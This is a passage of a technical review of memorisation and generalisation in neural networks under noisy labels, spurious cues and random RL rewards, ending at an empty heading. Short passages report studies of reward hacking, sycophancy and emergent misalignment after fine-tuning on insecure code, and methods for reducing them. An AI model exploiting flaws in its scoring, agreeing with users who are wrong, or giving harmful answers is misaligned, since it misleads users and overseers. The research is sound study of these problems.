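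The strength score does have an advantage in modular multiplication, where the solution does not look wave-like when the numbers are in their usual order. Selecting neurons by strength brought a noticeable gain there, while selecting them by their inverse participation ratio did not.

### How a transformer memorises a wrong sum

A filter can show that the rule survived, but not how the network stores a wrong answer on top of it. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in small transformers trained from scratch on two tasks.

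The first task was adding two four-digit numbers, with 40,000 sums in the training data. In the main experiment, 5% of these sums had a wrong answer that differed from the true one in every digit. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but the training data might give 7143. The second task was two-hop reasoning, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer, the network has to combine two facts from its training data, that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. The training data also included 6,400 two-hop questions, some with a wrong answer.

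On the addition task, the network first learned to add. By step 4,000, it predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorise the wrong answers after about step 5,000. By the end, it reproduced the wrong answers and still added new numbers almost perfectly. On the two-hop reasoning task, the network also learned the rule before it memorised the wrong answers, although it never gave the true answer to all of the mislabelled questions.

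Du and colleagues then examined the finished addition network with a *logit lens*, which feeds an inner layer's activations directly into the output layer to find what the network would answer at that point. For the mislabelled sums, the second-last layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. In the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The network was still calculating the right answer and replacing it with the memorised one at the end. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit of a mislabelled sum, the network gave the rest of the true answer almost perfectly.

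To test which parts of the network cause a given answer, they used *activation patching*. The experimenter runs the network on one input, runs it again on another, and then repeats the first run with one component's output replaced by its output from the second run. If the answer hardly changes, the component was not important for it. Du and colleagues measured the effect as

faithfulness = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

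where each term is the network's raw score for the original answer. Suppose this score is 10 in the first run, 2 with the other input and 4 after patching. Faithfulness is then (4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.25, so replacing this one component removed three quarters of the difference.

To study memorisation, they kept the input the same and took the replacement activations from an earlier copy of the network, saved before it had memorised the wrong answers. In the early copy, for example, one neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data gave 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. For this sum, the neuron's activation was 2.07 in the early copy but only 0.18 in the finished network. For other sums, its pattern of activity stayed largely the same, with some added noise.

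Patching whole layers confirmed that the effect extended beyond one neuron. When Du and colleagues restored the early activations in the later layers, the network lost much of its support for the memorised answers, but its performance on new sums hardly changed. They call the mechanism *outlier heuristics*. The network memorises a wrong answer by making small exceptions in neurons it already uses for adding.

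The two-hop task allowed another test, because a network that has memorised the answer to the question about Adam no longer needs to work out who his mentor is. The experimenters erased from one layer everything about the mentor's identity that a linear classifier could detect. As expected, this hurt performance most on new questions, but it also substantially weakened the memorised answers, so the network had reused an intermediate step of the reasoning when it memorised them.

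At most 10% of the labels in these experiments were wrong, a much smaller share than in the modular experiments, so the results show how the rule and memorised labels coexist when the rule clearly dominates. Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse if the share of wrong labels keeps rising.

### Whether the rule or the wrong labels come first

Du and colleagues' result fits the earlier finding by Arpit and colleagues that networks learn patterns before they memorise. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, however, reports that in modular addition, accuracy on the wrong labels rose earlier than accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with several training algorithms and in both small and large networks. The gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong.

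| | Modular addition | Four-digit addition | Two-hop reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer | Transformer, 4 layers | Transformer, 8 layers |
| Examples per training step | All, about 6,400 | 2,048 of 40,000 | 512 |
| Wrong labels | Up to 80% | 2 to 10% | 5 to 10% |
| Order | Wrong labels, then correct labels, then the rule | The rule, then wrong labels | The rule, then wrong labels |

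Part of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish fitting the correct labels from learning the rule. A network trained on modular addition at first memorises the correct labels as well as the incorrect ones, and learns the rule only much later, through grokking. Memorisation therefore comes first in modular addition, whichever labels the network fits faster. Du and colleagues name grokking as a counterexample to the claim that the rule always comes first.

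It remains to explain why the wrong labels pulled ahead of the correct ones. The 2026 paper's explanation relies on the whole training set contributing to each step. For a group of n examples with total gradient g, the initial progress per example is proportional to

g · (g_correct + g_wrong) / n

Suppose there are 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, the squared lengths of their total gradients are 9 and 4, and the dot product of the two gradients is −2 because they partly conflict. Progress per example is then (9 − 2)/90 ≈ 0.08 for the correct labels and (4 − 2)/10 = 0.2 for the wrong ones. The paper argues that small batches should weaken or remove the wrong labels' advantage, because each step contains different wrong labels, but the experimenters did not test this. The formula also doesn't fully explain the advantage. Dividing by a smaller number of examples does not by itself favour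 the wrong labels, because their total gradient is also a sum over fewer examples.

The task may matter as much as the batch size. Stephenson and colleagues showed that, at the start of training, an example contributes to learning mainly through features it shares with others of the same label. Randomly labelled pictures have few such features, so the label-dependent part of the gradient that the team measured was at first much larger for correct labels than for shuffled ones.

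Modular addition offers no such head start, since two pairs with the same answer never have the same number in the same position. Four-digit addition does offer one, since a number beginning with 1 plus a number beginning with 2, for example, must give a sum beginning with 3 or 4. This would explain why the rule appeared early in Du and colleagues' experiment but not in modular addition. It would not explain why the wrong labels were ahead.

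The MNIST test in the 2026 paper does not show memorisation, though the paper presents it as evidence that the effect extends beyond arithmetic. With 5% of the labels wrong, a network trained on the full dataset at each step matched 10.87% of the wrong labels after one step, but only 2.86% of the correct ones. If the network gives the true class for 2.86% of the digits, the other 97.14% of its predictions fall on the nine wrong classes, and about 97.14/9 = 10.8% will match a random wrong label by chance. After the second step, it matched 46% of the correct labels and 6% of the wrong ones. In modular addition, a random guess is right less than 1% of the time, so chance cannot produce the same false sign of memorisation.

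Networks tend to learn the general rule before they memorise examples when those with the same label have something obvious in common, but they can memorise first when this is not the case. To measure the effect of batch size, an experimenter would have to vary it while keeping the task and network the same.

### Recovering the rule from an image network

Image networks have no known solution to filter for, so experimenters use probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the class from one layer's activations. Ketha and Ramaswamy built one from the same corrupted labels the network was trained on. For each label, they collect the layer's activations for all training images with that label and find the subspace spanned by the directions that account for 99% of the variation. A new image gets the label whose subspace makes the smallest angle with its activations.

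Shuffling 80% of the MNIST labels left 72% of them wrong. A plain network trained on these labels classified 34% of new digits correctly, while the probe classified over 80% correctly from the network's later layers. For a convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing, the figures were 25% and about 75%. With partly shuffled labels, the probe beat the network in at least one layer in every combination of network, dataset and noise level except an 18-layer residual network with 20% of labels shuffled. The best layer was sometimes in the middle and sometimes near the end.

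The probe can succeed with such bad labels because the errors are spread out. Among the images labelled "3", about 28% really are threes, and each of the other digits makes up only about 8%. So a method that summarises the whole group will still mostly find what is typical of a three.

But this also means that the probe can learn the classes by itself, so the experimenter has to test it on an untrained network too. In Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, the probe scored well above chance even on untrained networks. In some early layers of the residual network, with many labels shuffled, the probe scored higher before training than the network itself ever did, so little of the hidden ability in those layers comes from training.

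The evidence is better for the other networks. In most of them, the probe's accuracy rose with the network's test accuracy early in training. After the network's test accuracy peaked, it fell sharply, while the probe's accuracy in the best layers usually fell less and then levelled off. This suggests that the probe recovers something the network learned before it memorised the wrong labels.

Training the probe on the true labels makes its scores harder to interpret. Such a probe reached 95% on a network trained on completely shuffled MNIST labels. The network's activations still separate the digits, but it cannot have learned the digit classes from labels that carried no information about them. A classifier trained on the true labels can score even higher directly from the pixels, as Zhang and colleagues' kernel method did.

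Ketha and Ramaswamy also put the recovered ability back into the network. They used a simpler probe, which represents each label by the single direction along which the activations of that label's training images are strongest. Because this probe is linear, its directions can replace the weights of the network's output layer. The edited network then makes the same predictions as the probe, without retraining.

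In most of the networks, doing this late in training immediately raised test accuracy. The improvement shows that the layers before the output had kept enough information for better answers, but the existing output weights were using it badly. The method often failed on the residual network, whose later layers gave the probe no advantage. When the experimenters continued training on the corrupted labels after the edit, much of the gain often disappeared.

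An ordinary linear probe, trained to minimise its loss on the corrupted labels, usually did worse. In many layers its accuracy fell along with the network's. An experimenter who used only this probe might wrongly conclude that the network no longer held the rule.

### Whether memorised labels sit in particular layers or neurons

If the output layer is often at fault, memorisation may take place mainly in the last layers. Stephenson and colleagues tested this by training a 16-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100 with half the labels shuffled, then *rewinding* a single layer of the trained network to its weights from an earlier epoch. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer restored test accuracy to more than 90% of the best level the network had reached during training.

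The activations supported the same conclusion. In the early layers, the network still grouped mislabelled images with others of their true class. It regrouped them by their memorised labels only in the last few layers.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained networks with 10% of the labels wrong and came to a different conclusion. They also rewound individual layers, but measured how many of the wrong labels the network still reproduced. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on that number. The layers that mattered most varied between networks, and were largely the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.

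In a further test, they reset one layer to its starting weights, froze all the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network went back to predicting nearly all the wrong labels, although the retraining had not used them. The information about those labels must therefore have been in the other layers. If the wrong labels fail to return, that does not show that the information was in the reset layer, because the retrained layer may have settled on a different solution.

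The two studies used different networks, datasets and shares of wrong labels, and they measured different things. Stephenson and colleagues' test shows where a small change can stop memorised labels from spoiling the output, while Maini and colleagues' retraining test shows where information about those labels remains. A network could keep this information in many layers and convert it into a wrong answer near the end, much as the addition network did. Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer and did not detect memorisation, which also suggests that earlier layers store much of it.

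Maini and colleagues then looked for the individual neurons behind each prediction. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they switched off the most important channels one at a time until the prediction changed, choosing channels whose removal did little harm to other images. They had to switch off 5.1 channels on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The channels were scattered over many layers.

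They conclude that a few neurons hold each memorised label. But the count may be low partly because a memorised label goes against everything the image has in common with its class, so a small disturbance may be enough to return the prediction to that class. Du and colleagues' results suggest instead that memorised answers depend on many parts of the input and on neurons that the network also uses for the rule. Of the networks described here, only the squaring networks of Doshi and colleagues had clearly separate neurons for the rule and for memorised labels.

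### Giving each example its own neurons

An experimenter can design training to keep memorisation separate, even if ordinary training does not. Maini and colleagues do this with *example-tied dropout*. In each layer, a fixed share of the channels is active for every image. Each image also has its own small, fixed selection from the remaining channels, which is active only when the network trains on that image. Features that help with many images can develop in the shared channels, while the network can easily store a single image's label in the channels tied to it. At test time, the experimenter switches off all the tied channels.

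The table shows a nine-layer network trained with 10% of the labels wrong.

| Dataset | Tied channels | Correct labels fitted | Wrong labels fitted | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | On | 99.9% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Off | 90.8% | 3.1% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | On | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| MNIST | Off | 99.2% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | On | 99.9% | 99.6% | 89.5% |
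| SVHN (house numbers) | Off | 95.8% | 1.4% | 89.6% |

Almost all the memorised labels disappeared, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 3.4 points. With ordinary dropout at a comparable setting, the network still fit 99.5% of the wrong labels. However, the method also lowered the network's accuracy on the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 training images by 9 points. Most of the images it newly got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset, so the tied channels had stored them too.

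In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) applied the method to shortcuts, mainly using CelebA, the hair-colour task in which blond men are the exceptions. In an ordinary 50-layer network, changing the prediction for a blond man took fewer channels than changing it for people in the other groups. Switching off the channels identified for one blond man in the training data improved test accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy in about three quarters of cases.

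They then trained the network with tied channels. Worst-group accuracy on new photographs was about 45% with these channels on and about 80% with them off.

The shared channels had learned enough about hair colour to reach 80%, but the tied channels were overriding them. This is more surprising than the result for wrong labels, because the exceptions to a shortcut have correct labels, and storing them in separate channels might have made the shared ones rely even more on gender. As with memorisation-aware training, the gain on CelebA is large partly because the baseline is weak.

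## How to run these tests on language models

Most of the networks described so far learned their task from the experimenter's data alone. A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of text, and the experimenter then *fine-tunes* it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The model may already have learned the general rule from the original text, so high accuracy on new examples does not show that it learned the rule from the damaged data. That text may also have included the test questions and their answers, in which case leaving them out of the fine-tuning data does not make them new to the model.

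The experimenter can also choose between two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers she supplies, much as a classifier learns labels, and she can shuffle those answers across prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them, and she can randomise the scores.

### Shuffled labels in fine-tuning

Label shuffling carries over to supervised fine-tuning almost unchanged. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in text. They gave up to half of the training examples wrong labels and saw three phases:

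- *Fitting.* Performance on the training and validation data rises quickly as the model learns common patterns.
- *Settling.* For several epochs, neither changes much. The model ignores the wrong labels, matching them less often than random guesses would.
- *Memorisation.* The model rapidly fits the wrong labels, and validation performance falls.

The long settling phase in the middle is unusual. A pre-trained image network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 began memorising at once, and a copy of BERT with random starting weights had no settling phase either. The later language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa did have one. So pre-training on text seems to matter, and the effect does not extend to every pre-trained network.

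During the pause, the exact stopping time hardly matters. With 30% noise, stopping there lowered validation performance by only 0.9%. The wrong labels also have conspicuously high losses at that stage. Sorting the training examples into clusters by loss identified the wrong labels with an F1 score above 90% in every experiment. (F1 combines the share of wrong labels found with the share of flagged labels that really are wrong.)

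BERT's resistance to noise also makes it worse at learning rare classes, which look much like noise. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the sentences containing place names, BERT needed about 25 examples before it predicted that class at all, and about 100 before its performance levelled off.

Later models have not always been so robust. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the effects of wrong labels and errors in the input text on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). To create wrong labels, the experimenters flipped positive and negative in the sentiment task, replaced the answer with one from another training example in question answering, and replaced the correct translation with an unrelated sentence in the English-to-French task. To create input errors, they misspelled about 10% of the words in a text or introduced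 grammatical mistakes such as "a apple" at a rate of about 15%.

The table gives accuracy for sentiment, F1 for question answering and BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, for translation.

| Task and model | Clean | 20% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | 40% typos | 40% grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
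| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
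| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong labels did the most damage overall, but some results are odd. Llama-2 classified sentiment better with 30% of the labels wrong than with none, and its question answering collapsed at 30% and then partly recovered at 40%. Differences of a few points probably mean little. Typos and wrong labels also corrupt the data by different amounts. If 40% is the share of texts affected, the typos change only about one word in 25 across the dataset, whereas a wrong label makes the whole answer wrong.

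Qwen2 fell to 57.7%, not far above chance, while BERT was barely affected. One reason may be the number of classes. With only two, every flipped label supports the same wrong answer, so 40% noise leaves the correct answer a majority of only 60 to 40. Another may be that Tänzer and colleagues kept the version of BERT with the best validation score. Spreading the errors over many wrong answers might explain why the larger models lost so little in translation, but Qwen2 should then have lost little in question answering too, and it lost 18 points.

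An experimenter still needs the memorised fraction on the training examples to tell how many wrong labels the models stored, because none of these scores measures that.

### Facts first learned by rote

A network that fits random labels usually learns nothing that helps it with new inputs. Language models can make more use of what they memorise, because they can connect it to language they already understand. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented facts, which the models could not have seen before. They used five relations, such as "mother" and "author", with 100 pairs of names for each.

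In the first phase, a model memorised the pairs of names with a meaningless symbol between them, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". In the second, the experimenters fine-tuned it on some of the same pairs using an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" They then tested it on the remaining pairs and on reworded versions of the question.

The table shows results for 100 author facts and a single training question. The last two columns give the accuracy of the model's answers after the second phase.

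| Epochs of rote learning | Accuracy with the symbol | Facts in phase two | Epochs of phase two | Training question | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 50 | 1 | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 50 | 1 | 94% | 89% |
| 20 | 100% | 50 | 1 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 8 | 100% | 76% |

One fact and one question were enough for the model to answer most reworded questions about all 100 facts, and more thorough memorisation helped. The probability of the right answer stayed the same for unrelated questions, so the model had not simply learned to produce the second name whenever it saw the first. The pattern held for eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and partly carried over to questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

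Here, "generalise" means only that the models could recall memorised pairs when asked about them in new ways. No rule could supply a pair they had not memorised, because nothing about Gene Finley's name predicts the mother's name. The result is closer to Du and colleagues' finding that a network can memorise answers using mechanisms it already has for the general rule than to evidence that memorising noise teaches a rule.

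### A planted cue in restaurant reviews

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) planted a cue in text by filtering restaurant reviews so that mentions of ambiance went with high sentiment scores (3 or 4) in the training data. They reversed the relationship in the test data.

They tested whether consistency training removes such faults. This training rewards a model for agreeing with itself, for example by sampling several answers and fine-tuning the model on the one it is most confident in. They tried seven variants on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The effect on the restaurant cue was close to neutral. The same methods mostly reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, but mostly increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

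The neutral result is not surprising, because a model's agreement with itself doesn't show whether ambiance or the rest of the review is the better guide to the score. Removing a shortcut requires other information, such as what the cue is or an assumption about how shortcuts appear in the weights.

### Removing a correlation during fine-tuning

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) assume that an incidental feature shared by every fine-tuning example, such as a malicious tone, pushes the weights in the same direction each time, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. The largest single component of the total weight change should then come from the shared feature.

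Their method, GRASP, works with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune by adding a small correction ΔW to each of many weight matrices:

1. Fine-tune the model normally.
2. For each correction ΔW, find its strongest component, which has an output direction u and an input direction v. Then discard the corrections.
3. Fine-tune again from the original model, removing that component from each gradient g before every step:

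g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For example, if u and v both point along the first coordinate, uvᵀ has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the formula sets the top left entry of every gradient to zero. The original weights in that direction stay as they were, which matters because the model may use them for legitimate purposes.

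Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved a lower limit on how closely u and v match the true directions of the flavour. Apart from an error that shrinks as the dataset grows, the match, with 1 being perfect, is at least

1 − 2m / (a√r)

where m is the size of the average task gradient, a the size of the average flavour gradient, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. With m a tenth of a and r = 25, the match is at least 1 − 0.2/5 = 0.96.

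Two of their three tests concern *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The third uses financial advice from Reddit, and 70% of its training documents lean politically right.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers on other subjects | 4.0% | 0.0% |
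| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers on other subjects | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Financial advice | Probability of right-leaning answers on politics (0.336 before fine-tuning) | 0.473 | 0.397 |

After three epochs on the insecure code, the model fine-tuned with GRASP performed the task almost as often as the one with ordinary fine-tuning, 92.3% against 93.9%. Its financial answers scored 0.99 for substance on a five-point scale, against 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning. The original model had scored 1.69, so both kinds of fine-tuning made the answers worse.

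GRASP has the advantage of needing no labels for the cue. But the experimenters chose their datasets because they plausibly meet the method's assumptions, and the flavour in these datasets is mainly a style of answering that spreads to other subjects. In the restaurant reviews, by contrast, the cue is part of the input and competes with another way to predict the same score. Sentiment is also a much simpler task than writing code, so the strongest component of the weight change might be the task itself, in which case GRASP would remove the task instead of the cue.

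### Averaging over edited inputs

If the experimenter knows the cue, she can leave the model alone and edit its inputs. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, make one version of each text for every possible value of the cue, put all of them to the model and average its predictions:

f(x) = Σ wₛ M(x with the cue set to s)

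M is the model's predicted probability, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. The set of edited versions is the same whatever cue the original text had, so with fixed weights the cue can no longer influence the result.

In their account of a shortcut, changing the cue adds a constant to the model's log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p:

log-odds of the prediction = log-odds from the content + λ(s)

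λ(s) = ln( P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0) )

Suppose the task is to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and one gender accounts for 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals in the training data. Then λ is ln 19, or about 2.9, for that gender and −2.9 for the other. Bayat and colleagues' remedy uses the same quantity as a shift during training. If the content of a biography suggests "attorney" with a probability of 80%, the model gives 99% for one gender and 17% for the other, which average 58%. If the content suggests 20%, the average is 42%. Averaging with fixed weights therefore keeps the biographies in the right order but moves the probabilities too close to 50%.

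The experimenters fine-tuned six models on data with a cue strength of 95% and reversed the cue in the test data. One task was the occupation test. In the other, a model judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the cue was a closing remark such as "I think this solution is correct". The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random example of label 1 above a random example of label 0. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

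| Method | Grading solutions | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| Weights from the model's own text probabilities | 0.745 | 0.930 |
| Fine-tuning on data without the correlation | 0.688 | 0.938 |

These models had trained on the input text as well as the label. When they trained on the label alone, equal weights worked better on both tasks than weights from the model's text probabilities. Matton and colleagues therefore use checks on unlabelled data to choose between the two weightings.

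An experimenter should run the changed-cue test before fine-tuning as well as after. Otherwise, she may attribute to her own data a shortcut that the model already had. On the grading task, models without any fine-tuning scored 0.113 with the reversed remarks, so they tended to agree with the user before the experimenters had planted anything. Equal weights raised this score to 0.609.

The edits can also be used to measure how strongly the model relies on the cue, by averaging the change in log-odds when the cue changes. This requires no labels, but someone has to identify the cue and edit it without changing anything else. The closing remarks were easy to swap, but changing gender in the biographies required another language model.

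### Random rewards as the counterpart of shuffled labels

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now a standard way to train models in mathematics. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A popular algorithm called GRPO converts the rewards into *advantages*:

A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

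Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The experimenter randomises the signal by replacing the program with a coin flip. If the model writes four answers and two of them get a reward, those two have an advantage of +1 and the other two −1, whether the answers are right or wrong.

The coin is flipped again for every answer, whereas a shuffled label stays fixed, so the model has nothing to memorise. The model also trains only on its own answers. If accuracy still rises, the improvement must come from something the model already had or from the questions themselves.

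In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose substantially from 49.4%.

| What the program rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The most common of the original model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
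| Answers chosen by coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families. They also helped Qwen less on newer questions. On a 2024 mathematics competition, each type of reward raised accuracy by 10.2 points. On the 2025 competition, held after the models' training data ended, rewards for anything other than correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

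Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers at first and in over 90% after training. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. The increase in code use cannot explain all of the improvement, however. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, using code in 90% of answers would have given an overall accuracy of 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 = 57.6%, and using it in every answer 60.9%. The model trained with coin flips reached about 71%.

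In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of a word, typically to within 20% of its old value. A probability of 0.5, for example, can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. For a word at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, so clipping doesn't limit increases, because a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards could then strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

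### Memorised benchmark questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model was already likely to write the answers to the test. They gave it the first 60% of each question and checked whether it could complete the question word for word, and whether it then gave the right answer.

| Model and test | Completed the question exactly | Gave the right answer |
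|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Mathematical skill isn't enough to work out the missing part of a question, so Qwen's success at this on MATH-500 is strong evidence that the test was in its training data. Qwen had no such advantage on LiveMathBench, a newer test.

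They generated random arithmetic expressions to make a test that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen on 700 expressions with five or ten steps and tested it on 300 others. Because the answers had many decimal places, they gave partial credit for close ones. Qwen improved steadily when the rewards were correct. Random rewards made training unstable and produced marginal gains at most, and rewarding wrong answers more than right ones quickly ruined performance.

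This supports their explanation, but arithmetic with long decimals differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty, so the comparison does not isolate memorisation. They also found that Qwen performs much worse with its official chat template, the standard text placed around each question. Much of its apparent improvement on MATH-500 only restored the performance the original model already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who examined several such claims, argue that reinforcement learning should at least improve results more than better prompting does without further training.

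Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside Qwen. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. If the model gives every word a probability of one half, for example, the perplexity is 2. During training with wrong rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, but the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama, both rose. So the training made Qwen better at producing these answers but worse at modelling text in general.

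They then copied activations from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time. Copying at layers up to 20 restored many of the new correct answers, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons in these layers raised or lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests.

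The evidence that retrieval happens is stronger than the evidence for where it happens, because copying activations from much earlier layers also worked well. Another weakness is that Yan and colleagues treated a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include any question it had learned to solve. Tests with incomplete questions partly address this problem, because after training the model completed more of the selected MATH-500 questions but showed no clear improvement on those from LiveMathBench.

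### Gains on questions that no model has seen

Memorised questions cannot explain every gain from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report such gains in a Llama model and in QwQ, another model from the makers of Qwen, although earlier attempts with Llama had mostly failed. They also calculated that clipping provides too weak a signal to explain the gains. Clipping mainly makes a model more certain of its answers, which helps only sometimes. They think accurate models benefit more because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

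Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated word problems and saved copies of OLMo-2, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. They trained each copy with correct rewards and with coin flips:

- Early in pre-training, neither kind of reward helped. The average gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points.
- At the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%. Coin flips added 4.3.
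- Shortly afterwards, once the developers had switched to a selection of higher-quality and more task-focused text, coin flips added 26.8 points on average, from a start of 13.5%.

To test Chen and colleagues' explanation, they trained the last two of these copies on the same answers with the same random rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by accident was the same for both. The later copy still gained 4.5 points against the earlier copy's 0.6 on one set of answers, and 13.7 against 2.9 on the other, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

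Another experiment replaced the questions with random symbols. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, coin-flip training raised one copy's accuracy from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model evidently needs an indication of which ability to use, but not an actual problem.

Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to probe for hidden abilities. As the previous section described, a probe trained on labels may learn the rule from them. Random rewards avoid this problem because a coin flip contains no information about which answers are correct. However, the results vary widely. Across twelve copies from the later stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points in only three. A model's failure to improve is therefore weak evidence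 about what it can do.

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both Wu, Zhang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues make a good case that memorised questions inflated Qwen's gains on MATH-500. The OLMo-2 results show that a model can also gain on questions it has never seen, so gains don't require contamination. But the model may have been familiar with the *type* of question from the task-focused text. It is still unclear how coin-flip rewards bring out either kind of knowledge, and the role of clipping is disputed.

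### Fresh questions and a random-reward control

To show that reinforcement learning taught a model something, an experimenter should test it on questions generated after the model's training data ended. If she has to use an existing benchmark, she can first give the model incomplete questions to check whether it has memorised them. She should also test the model as it was before reinforcement learning, using the prompt that works best for it, so that she doesn't mistake learning a format for learning mathematics.

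She then needs a control, which is a second copy of the model trained on the same questions for the same number of steps, but with rewards assigned by coin flip. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with coin-flip rewards, so only 7.7 points depended on the rewards being correct. That figure is rough, since the two kinds of training may improve different answers. Without the control, though, all 29.1 points would have looked like the result of correct rewards.

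The control is still necessary with new questions, because OLMo-2 gained from coin flips on newly generated problems. One control run is not enough, because results varied widely between runs. Of the eight runs behind the average gain of 26.8 points, four ended with an accuracy between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four did much worse.

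## How far results from planted faults apply to real data

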